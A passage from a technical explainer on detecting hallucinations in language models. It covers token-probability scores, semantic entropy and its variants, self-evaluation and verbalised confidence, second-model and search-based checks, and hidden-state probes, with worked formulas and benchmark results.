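The importance uᵢ of each token lies between 0 and 1, and the importances in an answer add up to 1. If they are all equal, the formula reduces to length normalisation.

Suppose each word in the answer "Mars is the Red Planet" is one token. If "Mars" has an importance of 0.8 and the other four words 0.05 each, MARS gives "Mars" a weight of 0.5 and each other word 0.125. If the model gives "Mars" a probability of 0.4 and every other word 0.9, the length-normalised score is 0.77 and the MARS score is 0.60. If the improbable word is "is" instead, so that the doubt is about the phrasing rather than the planet, the length-normalised score is still 0.77, but the MARS score rises to 0.81.

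Bakman and colleagues measured the importance of a phrase by masking it and having a small model judge whether the shortened answer was still equivalent to the full one. They scored whole phrases because the later tokens of a name are nearly certain once the name has begun. The high probability of "-speare" after "Shake", for example, is little evidence that Shakespeare is the right answer. They then trained a model with 110 million parameters to assign all the importance weights in one pass, which adds about 1.5% to the computation needed to run a 7-billion-parameter model.

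Across five open-weight models, MARS raised the AUROC of the length-normalised score by an average of 4.9 points (hundredths of AUROC) on TriviaQA, 2.4 on Natural Questions and 1.3 on WebQA. On 415 medical questions, the gain was only 0.5 points and AUROC stayed near 0.63, possibly because medical answers often run to several sentences. Semantic entropy scored 0.8 to 6.0 points higher than MARS on a single answer in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, although the paper describes MARS as competitive with it.

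A single answer doesn't show the alternatives. If "Mars" had a probability of 0.4, the other 0.6 could have gone to "The planet Mars" or to "Jupiter", and only "Jupiter" would be a reason to doubt the answer. Sampling more answers can distinguish these two cases.

### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Naive entropy treats each string of words as a separate outcome, so a model that phrases one fact in ten ways looks very uncertain. Semantic entropy treats each meaning as an outcome. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues compute it as follows:

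1. **Sample.** Draw several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiment, and record the probability of each.
2. **Cluster.** Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other being true. A language model judges this in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as equivalent replies. Compare each new answer with the first member of every existing cluster, and start a new cluster if none matches.
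3. **Add up.** Sum the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, then divide by the total over all clusters so that the results add up to 1.
4. **Take the entropy.** With P(Cᵢ) for the probability of cluster i:

semantic entropy = −[P(C₁) ln P(C₁) + P(C₂) ln P(C₂) + …]

The discrete version needs only text. It replaces P(Cᵢ) with the share of samples that fall in cluster i. Suppose ten samples form clusters of 6, 3 and 1. The discrete semantic entropy is then

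−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Ten identical answers would give 0, even if they were all wrong. An evaluator reverses the sign of the entropy to turn it into a truth score.

Token probabilities help most when there are few samples. Two samples with different meanings always have a discrete entropy of 0.69. If the model gave one of them a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.02, the probability-weighted entropy is 0.11, which better reflects how much more probable the first one was.

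Some papers report semantic entropy using a different formula. Bakman and colleagues average −ln P(C) over the clusters, so a rare meaning gets the same weight as a common one. With the shares above, this gives 1.34 instead of 0.90. Comparing results between papers therefore requires checking which formula each one used.

Semantic entropy also belongs to the question as a whole, so in the example it is 0.90 whether the user receives the answer found in six samples or the one found in only one. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, call scores of this kind "uncertainty" and scores that depend on the particular answer "confidence". In their tests, the confidence scores better predicted whether an individual answer was right.

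### The experiment that established the method

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open and SVAMP (elementary arithmetic). They used six open-weight models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They prompted the models to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", and GPT-4 labelled the answers by comparing them with the reference answers. They used 400 test questions from each dataset, plus another 400 to train the detectors that required training.

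The table shows the mean AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | How it works | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | entropy over meanings, ten samples | 0.790 |
| P(True) | the model judges its own answer after seeing the samples and up to 20 labelled examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | entropy over strings, with length normalisation | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | logistic regression on the model's final hidden state | 0.687 |

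Discrete semantic entropy performed about as well as the standard version. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, while P(True) seemed to improve with model size. The 0.10 gap between semantic and naive entropy is the clearest evidence that grouping by meaning matters, because the two methods differ in little else.

The trained classifier performed worse when its training questions came from one of the other four datasets. Semantic entropy doesn't require training questions, which is its main advantage for an operator who can't predict what users will ask.

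Semantic entropy can detect only arbitrary errors, or confabulations, whereas a classifier can in principle learn to detect any kind of error. Because semantic entropy still outperformed their classifier, Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations make up a large part of the errors. But their classifier, a logistic regression trained on 400 answers, may simply have been weak. Tan and colleagues trained a small neural network on hidden states from the best-performing layer. When tested on the dataset it was trained on, it outperformed semantic entropy in six of eight comparisons, even when all the errors were inconsistent ones.

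The answers in the experiment were also single sentences. The same paper extends the method to biographies written by GPT-4 by splitting them into claims. Worked solutions in arithmetic raise separate problems.

### When clustering goes wrong

Llama 2 Chat 70B correctly answered 1 October 1998 when asked "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" Of three further samples that Farquhar and colleagues print, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put them in separate clusters. This two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.64 nats, and semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Naive entropy classified it correctly because the sentences were so similar.

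A looser rule would fix this. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues merged two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. But if the algorithm compares new answers only with the first member of a cluster, this rule can group answers that contradict each other. For example, if the first sample is "in 1998", then "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" would both join its cluster, and the score would not reflect their disagreement.

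Longer answers make entailment harder to judge. Duan and colleagues manually checked 120 questions whose answers averaged more than 20 tokens and found about 36.7% of the entailment predictions undesirable. Their entailment model was older than GPT-3.5, which Farquhar and colleagues prompted for this step, so the rate may be lower with a stronger model. But partial agreement is a problem for any method that must classify two answers as the same or different. A model asked which city Zeus was the patron god of might reply "Olympia" or "Greece", which are related but not equivalent.

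### Measuring disagreement without clusters

Several detectors avoid that decision by giving each pair of answers a degree of similarity.

**SAR** (Shifting Attention to Relevance), the method of Duan and colleagues, makes two adjustments. It first weights the negative log-probability of each token by how much the answer's meaning changes when that token is removed, much as MARS does. It then gives each sampled answer credit for others that resemble it:

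uncertainty of answer j = −log[pⱼ + (1/t) × Σ similarity(j, k) × pₖ]

The sum runs over all the other samples, p is the probability of an answer after token weighting, and t is a constant that controls how much similar answers count. SAR averages this quantity over the samples. An answer whose exact wording is improbable can therefore still count as certain if the model also produced close paraphrases of it.

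On TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, SAR had an average AUROC of 0.724 with four chat models, against 0.653 for semantic entropy. Some of this lead may come from the labels, which were based on ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5. ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong, which favours detectors that penalise long answers. Naive entropy does so without length normalisation, and it scored 0.675 that way but 0.644 with normalisation. When Yaldiz and colleagues used a judge model to label TriviaQA answers, SAR's lead over semantic entropy was 0.005 with Llama-3-8B and 0.022 with GPT-4o-mini.

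**Eccentricity** turns the sampled answers into points in space and measures how far they lie from their centre. Lin and colleagues start with an entailment model's probability that one answer entails another, averaged over both directions. This gives a table W of similarities between 0 and 1. From it they compute a matrix known as the normalised graph Laplacian:

Laplacian = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

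I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of W. The eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues supply coordinates for every answer, and similar answers end up close together. If vⱼ is the position of answer j relative to the average position, then:

eccentricity of the question = √(‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖² + …)

eccentricity of answer j = ‖vⱼ‖

The second formula gives an outlying answer a lower truth score than one in the middle of the group.

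Lin and colleagues also tried simpler formulas, including an answer's average similarity to the others. When they used this formula to keep only the half of TriviaQA questions on which Llama-13B's samples agreed most, accuracy rose from 62% to about 90%. The choice of formula mattered less than the choice of similarity measure. Scores based only on whether answers contradicted each other did worse than scores based on entailment. For example, when asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers that included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These don't contradict each other, so the contradiction-based score wrongly indicated low uncertainty.

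**Kernel language entropy** keeps the idea of entropy but applies it to a table of similarities. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". They scale the similarity table so that its diagonal adds up to 1, find its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and compute the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics:

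kernel language entropy = −(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + …)

For two answers with similarity a, the eigenvalues are (1 + a)/2 and (1 − a)/2. Unrelated answers (a = 0) give an entropy of 0.69 nats and identical ones (a = 1) give 0, as in discrete semantic entropy. A similarity of 0.8 gives 0.33, which two samples cannot produce under hard clustering.

Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. In practice, they build the similarity table by simulating heat spreading through a graph of the answers for a length of time the user chooses. If that time is too long, the entropy drops towards zero even when the answers are only loosely connected. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) covers LUQ, a related method for long texts that averages the entailment scores of all pairs instead of using eigenvalues.

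**SelfCheckGPT** checks each sentence of a passage against further passages sampled from the same prompt. A sentence that the other passages support gets a high truth score. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a review, lists five ways to do the check: comparing word representations, asking questions about the passages and comparing the answers, counting word sequences, running an entailment model, or prompting a language model. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) tested the method on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Prompting a language model worked best but required a lot of computation. Because the method scores whole sentences, it can't locate the error in a partly false one.

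The table compares what the detectors need and what they score.

| Detector | Token probabilities | Extra samples | What gets its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | yes | no | each answer |
| MARS | yes | no | each answer |
| Semantic entropy | yes | yes | each question |
| Discrete semantic entropy | no | yes | each question |
| SAR | yes | yes | each question |
| Eccentricity | no | yes | each question or each answer |
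| Kernel language entropy | no | yes | each question |
| SelfCheckGPT | no | yes | each sentence |

### Consistent errors

Better similarity measures can't help when the samples all agree on a wrong answer. The collapse in semantic entropy's performance that Tan and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ also occurred with three other models and on TriviaQA. Other detectors also did worse on these self-consistent errors. The ranges below cover the eight combinations of model and dataset.

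| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing. Suppose every wrong answer has an entropy of exactly 0, and so do 80% of the right ones. The detector then rates the other 20% of right answers, on which the model's samples varied, as more likely to be wrong than the actual errors. The 80% tie with the errors, and ties count as half, so AUROC is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

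The number of errors that count as consistent depends partly on the sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues sorted errors using samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5, and some of the errors they classed as consistent would probably have varied at the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used. At a temperature of 0, every sample is the same, so all methods that compare samples fail, as Lin and colleagues note. But raising the temperature can't reveal an error if the model assigns nearly all of the probability to the false answer.

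Repeated sampling misses errors that a model makes consistently, but a second model may reveal them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

### Using fewer samples

Drawing ten samples per question means generating ten answers in addition to the one being scored. Comparing the samples can require checking up to 45 pairs, each in both directions. Semantic entropy needs fewer comparisons when most answers fall into one cluster, but eccentricity and kernel language entropy always use every pair.

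Drawing fewer samples makes the estimate crude. If a model's answers have three meanings with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two samples will have the same meaning 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). The discrete entropy is 0 when they match, as if the model were certain, and 0.69 when they differ.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, correct for this with a Bayesian estimate. They start with a prior belief about how many meanings a question's answers tend to have, learned from 200 prompts, and about how probability is spread over those meanings. They update that belief with each sample, then average the entropy over the distributions that remain plausible. Two matching samples therefore lower the estimate without forcing it to 0.

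The estimate also uses token probabilities to set a lower bound on the probability of each sampled meaning, so even one sample is informative. If the model gave "It's Paris" a probability of 0.7, then the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.7, whatever other phrasings exist.

They tested it on TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SVAMP with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B, after fixing bugs in the original code for generating the data. The table shows AUROC averaged over the 12 combinations of dataset and model.

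| Detector | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian semantic entropy | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| Standard semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.685 | 0.765 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Log-probability of the answer, no extra samples | 0.637 | 0.637 |

The advantage over the discrete version is 0.07 with two samples but less than 0.02 with five. Ciosek and colleagues also varied the number of samples, drawing more for each question until the estimate was precise enough. This method matched the AUROC of the earlier estimators and used 59% as many samples on average.

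Other detectors also work with small samples. Lin and colleagues found that three samples were enough for a large gain in accuracy on the answers left after rejection. A version of SAR without the token weighting took 2.6 seconds per question with two samples and reached an AUROC of 0.685 on TriviaQA, while semantic entropy took 6.8 seconds with five samples and reached 0.634. The AUROC figures again depend on ROUGE labels, but the time saving does not.

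Whether two samples improve detection enough to justify the extra computation depends on the model. With Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimate from two samples had an AUROC of 0.737, far above the 0.594 of the answer's own log-probability. With Mistral-Small-24B, the Bayesian estimate scored 0.682 and the log-probability 0.672, and on SQuAD the log-probability was higher, 0.698 to 0.667. An operator who already has token probabilities should therefore test the log-probability first and add sampling only if it improves detection enough.

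## Detectors that ask a model or search for evidence

When a model gives the same false answer in every sample, comparing the samples can't expose the error. Other detectors prompt the model to judge its answer, rate its confidence, or answer a reworded question. Some use a second model or a search engine, which may supply facts the first model lacks.

### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models grade their own answers. The model first answers the question. A second prompt repeats the question, presents the reply as a "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The evaluator then reads the probabilities of A and B as the model's next token:

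P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If A has a probability of 0.54 and B of 0.36, P(True) is 0.60. The remaining 0.10 belongs to other tokens and drops out.

A variant first shows the model several of its own answers. For example, a model asked for the third president of the United States might answer Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. The prompt lists all five answers as "brainstormed ideas" and asks whether one of them, say Monroe, is correct. The model can then compare that answer with the others.

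Kadavath and colleagues tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Self-evaluation improved with size on almost every task. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and this gap grew with size. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 0.5 for most answers, though it still separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, meaning that answers scored at 0.8 were right about 80% of the time, and improved AUROC less. Brainstormed answers helped more on short-answer tasks than on GSM8K and programming.

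The trend with size looks weaker in newer models. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested five models on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MMLU (academic subjects) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). In their hybrid method, the model samples four answers, picks the best one, then judges it separately. The score is P(True) from that judgment minus the probability the model gave to "none of the above" when picking. The table shows AUROC for GPT-4.1 and for Ministral-3-3B, the smallest model.

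| Model and method | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, P(True) | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1, hybrid | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-3-3B, P(True) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Ministral-3-3B, hybrid | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The extra samples helped Ministral on two of the datasets and did little for GPT-4.1. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models judge their own answers about as reliably as large ones, but each model judged a different set of answers. Ministral got about 80% of the MedMCQA questions wrong, and many of those errors may have been easy to recognise. Its AUROC therefore doesn't show that it could check GPT-4.1's answers.

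### Verbalised confidence

Asking the model for a truth score takes the least compute of any way to get one. The user prompts the model for an answer and a confidence, given as a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase such as "highly likely". Asking for both in one reply needs no extra call, and the method needs only the model's text output.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied this method in *Just Ask for Calibration* because training from human feedback had made token probabilities less trustworthy. This training, usually called RLHF, teaches a model to produce the replies people prefer, which concentrates its probability on a few answers. Kadavath and colleagues had found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three tests. With two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86. It does not change the AUROC of P(True).

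Tian and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, the error was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.164 for P(True). They estimated P(True) from repeated replies because the model's probabilities were hidden. On science questions, asking for four guesses, each with a probability, cut the error of stated confidence from 0.234 to 0.065. Asking the model to reason step by step first did not help.

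A method can be well calibrated on average and still rank answers poorly. On smaller open-weight models, P(True) usually ranks answers better than stated confidence does. Li and colleagues found that it had a higher AUROC in 27 of 32 combinations of model and task type.

One reason is that models use few distinct confidence values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that each model's three most frequent scores covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions, but those answers were barely more accurate than its answers overall (79% compared with 78%).

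Those figures don't fit the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. If the figures describe one pooled set of answers, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.57, because so many right and wrong answers share the top score. Averaging over three datasets may explain part of the gap. Dai and Wang also found that a scale of 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better than 0 to 100 for every model. This change is easy to try, but evaluators should confirm the benefit on their own data. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't spread the scores out, since models still gave scores near the top.

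Stated confidence can be even less reliable in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A model's hidden states may contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states encode accuracy and stated confidence in almost unrelated directions.

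Prompt wording also matters. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but answered no when asked whether it knew the answer.

Recent models are still overconfident on average, but the size of the error depends on the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across 11 models. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easy science questions. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. For a margin of one year, the stated probability averaged 34%, while the true probability was 10%. Over all margins, the calibration error was 0.037 for models trained to reason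 at length and 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. Gemini was right on 82.7% of the questions. Had it stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its confidence did carry information about individual answers.

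Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. This doesn't contradict Kapikiran and colleagues, because the Brier score, unlike AUROC, also rewards accuracy.

Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that use tools to answer questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that no method can reliably estimate calibration error without true labels, so an operator can't discover such a gap from the confidence figures alone.

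### Rephrasing the question

Self-detection, which Yukun Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024, rewords the question instead of relying on random sampling. A model writes several versions of the question, the model under test answers each one separately, and the detector groups the answers by meaning. If the answers are spread across several groups, the truth score is low. For example, "How many symphonies did Jean Sibelius compose?" might become "What is the total number of Sibelius's symphonies?" If the model answers "seven" to one and "eight" to the other, its answer depends on the phrasing.

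Rephrasing the question can expose errors that repeated sampling misses. But Kim and colleagues found that many errors persist across every rephrasing, and self-detection misses these errors when the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

Usually the model under test writes its own rewordings of the questions, which adds no new knowledge. Using an equally capable second model changes little except the phrasing. A stronger model is more likely to preserve the meaning, while a weaker one may alter it, for example by replacing "symphonies" with "orchestral works", and then a different answer doesn't indicate an error. If the second model also answers the questions, the detector measures agreement between models, which has its own problems.

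### Cross-examination by a second model

In cross-examination, a method from Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023), one model acts as examiner of another model's answer. The examiner generates follow-up questions, checks the replies for contradictions, and gives a verdict. For example, if a model's output states that Sibelius composed eight symphonies, but it lists only seven when prompted for a list with dates, the examiner can reject the answer without having the correct number.

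An equally strong examiner, often a second copy of the same model, mostly adds this check for consistency. If both have learned the same falsehood, the follow-up answers can be fully consistent. A stronger examiner may also recognise false details. A weaker one can catch a plain mismatch between "eight" and a list of seven, but may miss subtler contradictions or treat a correct answer as wrong because it lacks information about the subject.

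Kadavath and colleagues tested a simpler form of this by having models of different sizes grade each other's answers with P(True). Larger models were better graders, and smaller models' answers were the easiest to grade for models of every size. A small model checking a large one is therefore the least promising pairing.

### Several models together

Shangbin Feng and colleagues (2024) use multi-model collaboration to check an answer in two ways. In the first, other models generate comments on the answer, and a final model then classifies it as trustworthy or not. In the second, other models generate arguments for a different answer to test whether the first model changes its own.

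The simplest version flags an answer when a second model disagrees with it. Suppose the first model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The invented figures below show how the second model affects how useful a disagreement is.

| Second model | Its errors | Errors both share | First model's errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
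| Stronger | 100 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Equal | 200 | 60 | 140 | 100 | 58% |
| Weaker | 400 | 60 | 140 | 260 | 35% |

"Errors both share" counts only identical wrong answers, which the detector can't flag. The weaker model catches as many errors as the equally strong one but raises far more false alarms. If a stronger model is available and affordable, it may make more sense to use its answers directly.

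A model from another family can help even if it is no stronger overall, provided it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the self-consistent errors of Qwen and Llama models, which is a reason to prefer a model from another family to a copy of the same model.

Some systems have a separate model judge each answer without discussion. In *ChainPoll*, Friel and Sanyal (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo five times whether an answer contained a hallucination, had it reason before each verdict, and used the share of "yes" replies as the score. This score averaged an AUROC of 0.781 on their four datasets, compared with 0.673 for a version of SelfCheckGPT. Friel and Sanyal worked for Galileo, which sells the method, and built the test set themselves. Five yes-or-no replies allow only six scores, so ties remain common.

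In a larger comparison, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-6-sol against five cheap "decision models", which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated answers caught and the share of sound answers passed. On claims that contradict known facts, gpt-6-sol scored 81.6% and the best decision model scored 78.9% at about 0.5% of the cost.

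Letting three decision models vote gained about one point over the best of them on factual errors, but did worse than the best model on the other types because two weaker models could outvote the strongest. A cascade worked better, with the strongest model deciding most cases and passing its least confident ones to the next model. On factual errors and on answers that conflicted with a supplied text, the cascade gained 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single decision model and matched or beat gpt-6-sol. It gained little or nothing on logical contradictions and failures to follow instructions.

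These results don't show that a cheap judge can check a frontier model, because much of the factual test set consisted of answers from ChatGPT and Llama, or answers into which GPT-4o had inserted an error. A judge's confidence also doesn't guarantee that it is right. Liu and colleagues found that gpt-6-sol made 69% of its errors with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

### Searching for evidence

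A search engine can contradict an error that every available model shares. Yaldiz and colleagues include a Google-based check in their toolkit, drawn from a 2023 system called FacTool. Such checks work in three steps:

1. **Write queries.** A model turns the question and answer into one or more searches.
2. **Retrieve.** The search engine returns pages or short extracts.
3. **Give a verdict.** A model reads the results and decides whether they support the answer, contradict it, or do neither.

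An error at any step can make the detector's verdict wrong. For example, Sibelius worked on an eighth symphony but never released it. If a model says he wrote eight symphonies and the detector searches for "Sibelius eighth symphony", the results will be about that work, and the detector could mistake them for support. A neutral query such as "number of Sibelius symphonies" is safer because it doesn't assume the answer.

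A detector's verdict can be wrong even when it has the right text. In Liu and colleagues' test on answers that models had written from supplied documents, gpt-6-sol and a decision model called pplx had the same balanced accuracy, about 82.7%. But gpt-6-sol missed 6% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 29% of the sound ones, while pplx missed 32% and wrongly flagged 3%. If 100 of 1,000 answers were false, about 27% of gpt-6-sol's flags would be correct, compared with 70% of pplx's. gpt-6-sol therefore suits a system in which people review every flag, while pplx suits one that discards flagged answers automatically.

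Faulty sources can also mislead a detector that searches for evidence. Pages may be outdated or repeat a popular myth, and several may contain the same copied mistake.

Some questions can't be answered from any document. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, which no page is likely to record. A search also won't find how many clips Natalia sold in a newly written arithmetic problem, although a calculator could work it out. A detector should report "no evidence" separately, because treating it as "false" penalises true answers about obscure subjects, and treating it as "true" accepts invented details.

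Access to the web also doesn't guarantee a better score. In Yaldiz and colleagues' TriviaQA test, the Google check ranked below semantic entropy for both models. This may be because its verdicts are coarse. When a detector outputs only "true" or "false", its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, because it can't rank answers with the same verdict by how doubtful they are.

### Calls, access and signs of failure

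The table counts model calls beyond the one that produced the answer. Only P(True) needs token probabilities, but an operator without them can estimate it by asking the model roughly ten times and counting how often it replies "True".

| Method | Extra model calls | Access | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 1, or 5 with four more samples | token probabilities | nearly every score is close to 0.5 or to 1 |
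| Verbalised confidence | 0, or 1 if asked afterwards | text | the same number on almost every answer |
| Self-detection, five rewordings | 6, plus comparisons of meaning | text | a false answer survives every rewording, or a rewording changes the question |
| Cross-examination | 2 per round, plus 1 for the verdict | text | the first model defends a false answer consistently, or the examiner rejects answers it doesn't know |
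| Multi-model collaboration | 1 per reviewer, plus 1 for the decision | text from each model | the models agree on the same wrong answer |
| Repeated judging, as in ChainPoll | 5 | text | five identical verdicts on answers that are wrong |
| Search | about 2, plus the searches | text and a search engine | "no evidence" on most questions, or support from pages that repeat one source |

An evaluator can find identical scores without labels by counting the values a detector produces. Finding shared errors requires labels, because two models can agree on a wrong answer just as they can on a right one. The evaluator takes labelled questions that the first model got wrong and counts how often the second gives the same wrong answer. Checking whether the models agree cannot catch that share of the first model's errors.

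## Detectors that read hidden states or learn from labelled answers

A classifier trained on labelled answers can learn to recognise wrong ones from a model's hidden states or token probabilities, if errors leave some trace there. It doesn't rely on disagreement between samples or models, so it can catch an error that the model would repeat every time. The evaluator needs labelled answers and usually an open-weight model. The classifier may also learn a pattern that only happens to accompany false answers in its training data.

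### How to build a probe

Building a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, takes six steps:

1. **Collect answers.** Put questions to the model and keep its replies.
2. **Label them.** Mark each reply right or wrong, by hand or with a judge model.
3. **Record hidden states.** Save the vectors at a few candidate layers and tokens as the model writes each answer.
4. **Fit a classifier** for each candidate.
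5. **Choose the layer and token** that work best on a separate set of validation questions.
6. **Test the chosen probe** on questions that played no part in steps 4 and 5.

The simplest classifier is a logistic regression:

truth score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, w · h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average penalty. The penalty is −ln(score) for a right answer and −ln(1 − score) for a wrong one. If w · h + b is 1.2, the score is 0.77, and the penalty is 0.26 if the answer is right and 1.47 if it is wrong.

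*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) replaced the single weighted sum with a small neural network. Its probe, SAPLMA, passes the hidden state of a statement's last token through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs a score between 0 and 1. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the network has about 1.1 million weights.

They trained it on 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, about half of them true. For the first five topics, they made true statements from table rows and false ones by substituting a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. The table shows its accuracy averaged over the six topics.

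| Layer (of 32) | OPT-6.7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 28 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

When prompted with a few labelled examples, OPT-6.7B itself judged the statements with an accuracy of 0.54. The best layer differs between the two models, so a layer number from one paper is a poor guide to another model. Azaria and Mitchell's figures of 71% and 83% come from the layers that did best on the test statements, which biases them slightly upward, a problem that step 5 avoids.

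The false statements were often easier to recognise than a real hallucination. One claims that the whale has "a long, tubular snout" for finding termites and ants. On a harder test of 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7B itself, accuracy fell to between 0.56 and 0.64, and the best layer was the 28th instead of the 20th. AUROC was better, at 0.66 to 0.76, because part of the problem was the threshold. The probe classified about 70% of the statements as true when only 49% were. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88, chosen using 30% of the statements, increased the 28th layer's accuracy on the rest to 0.71. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) repeated the study with more plausible falsehoods and with model-generated answers, and only partly confirmed the original findings.

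Azaria and Mitchell also checked whether the network was memorising its training data. Its training accuracy was 86% with the real labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones, so they concluded that it must exploit real structure. But they trained for only five passes over the data. A network with a million weights could probably memorise 5,000 labels with more training, so this check needs repeating whenever the training set-up changes.

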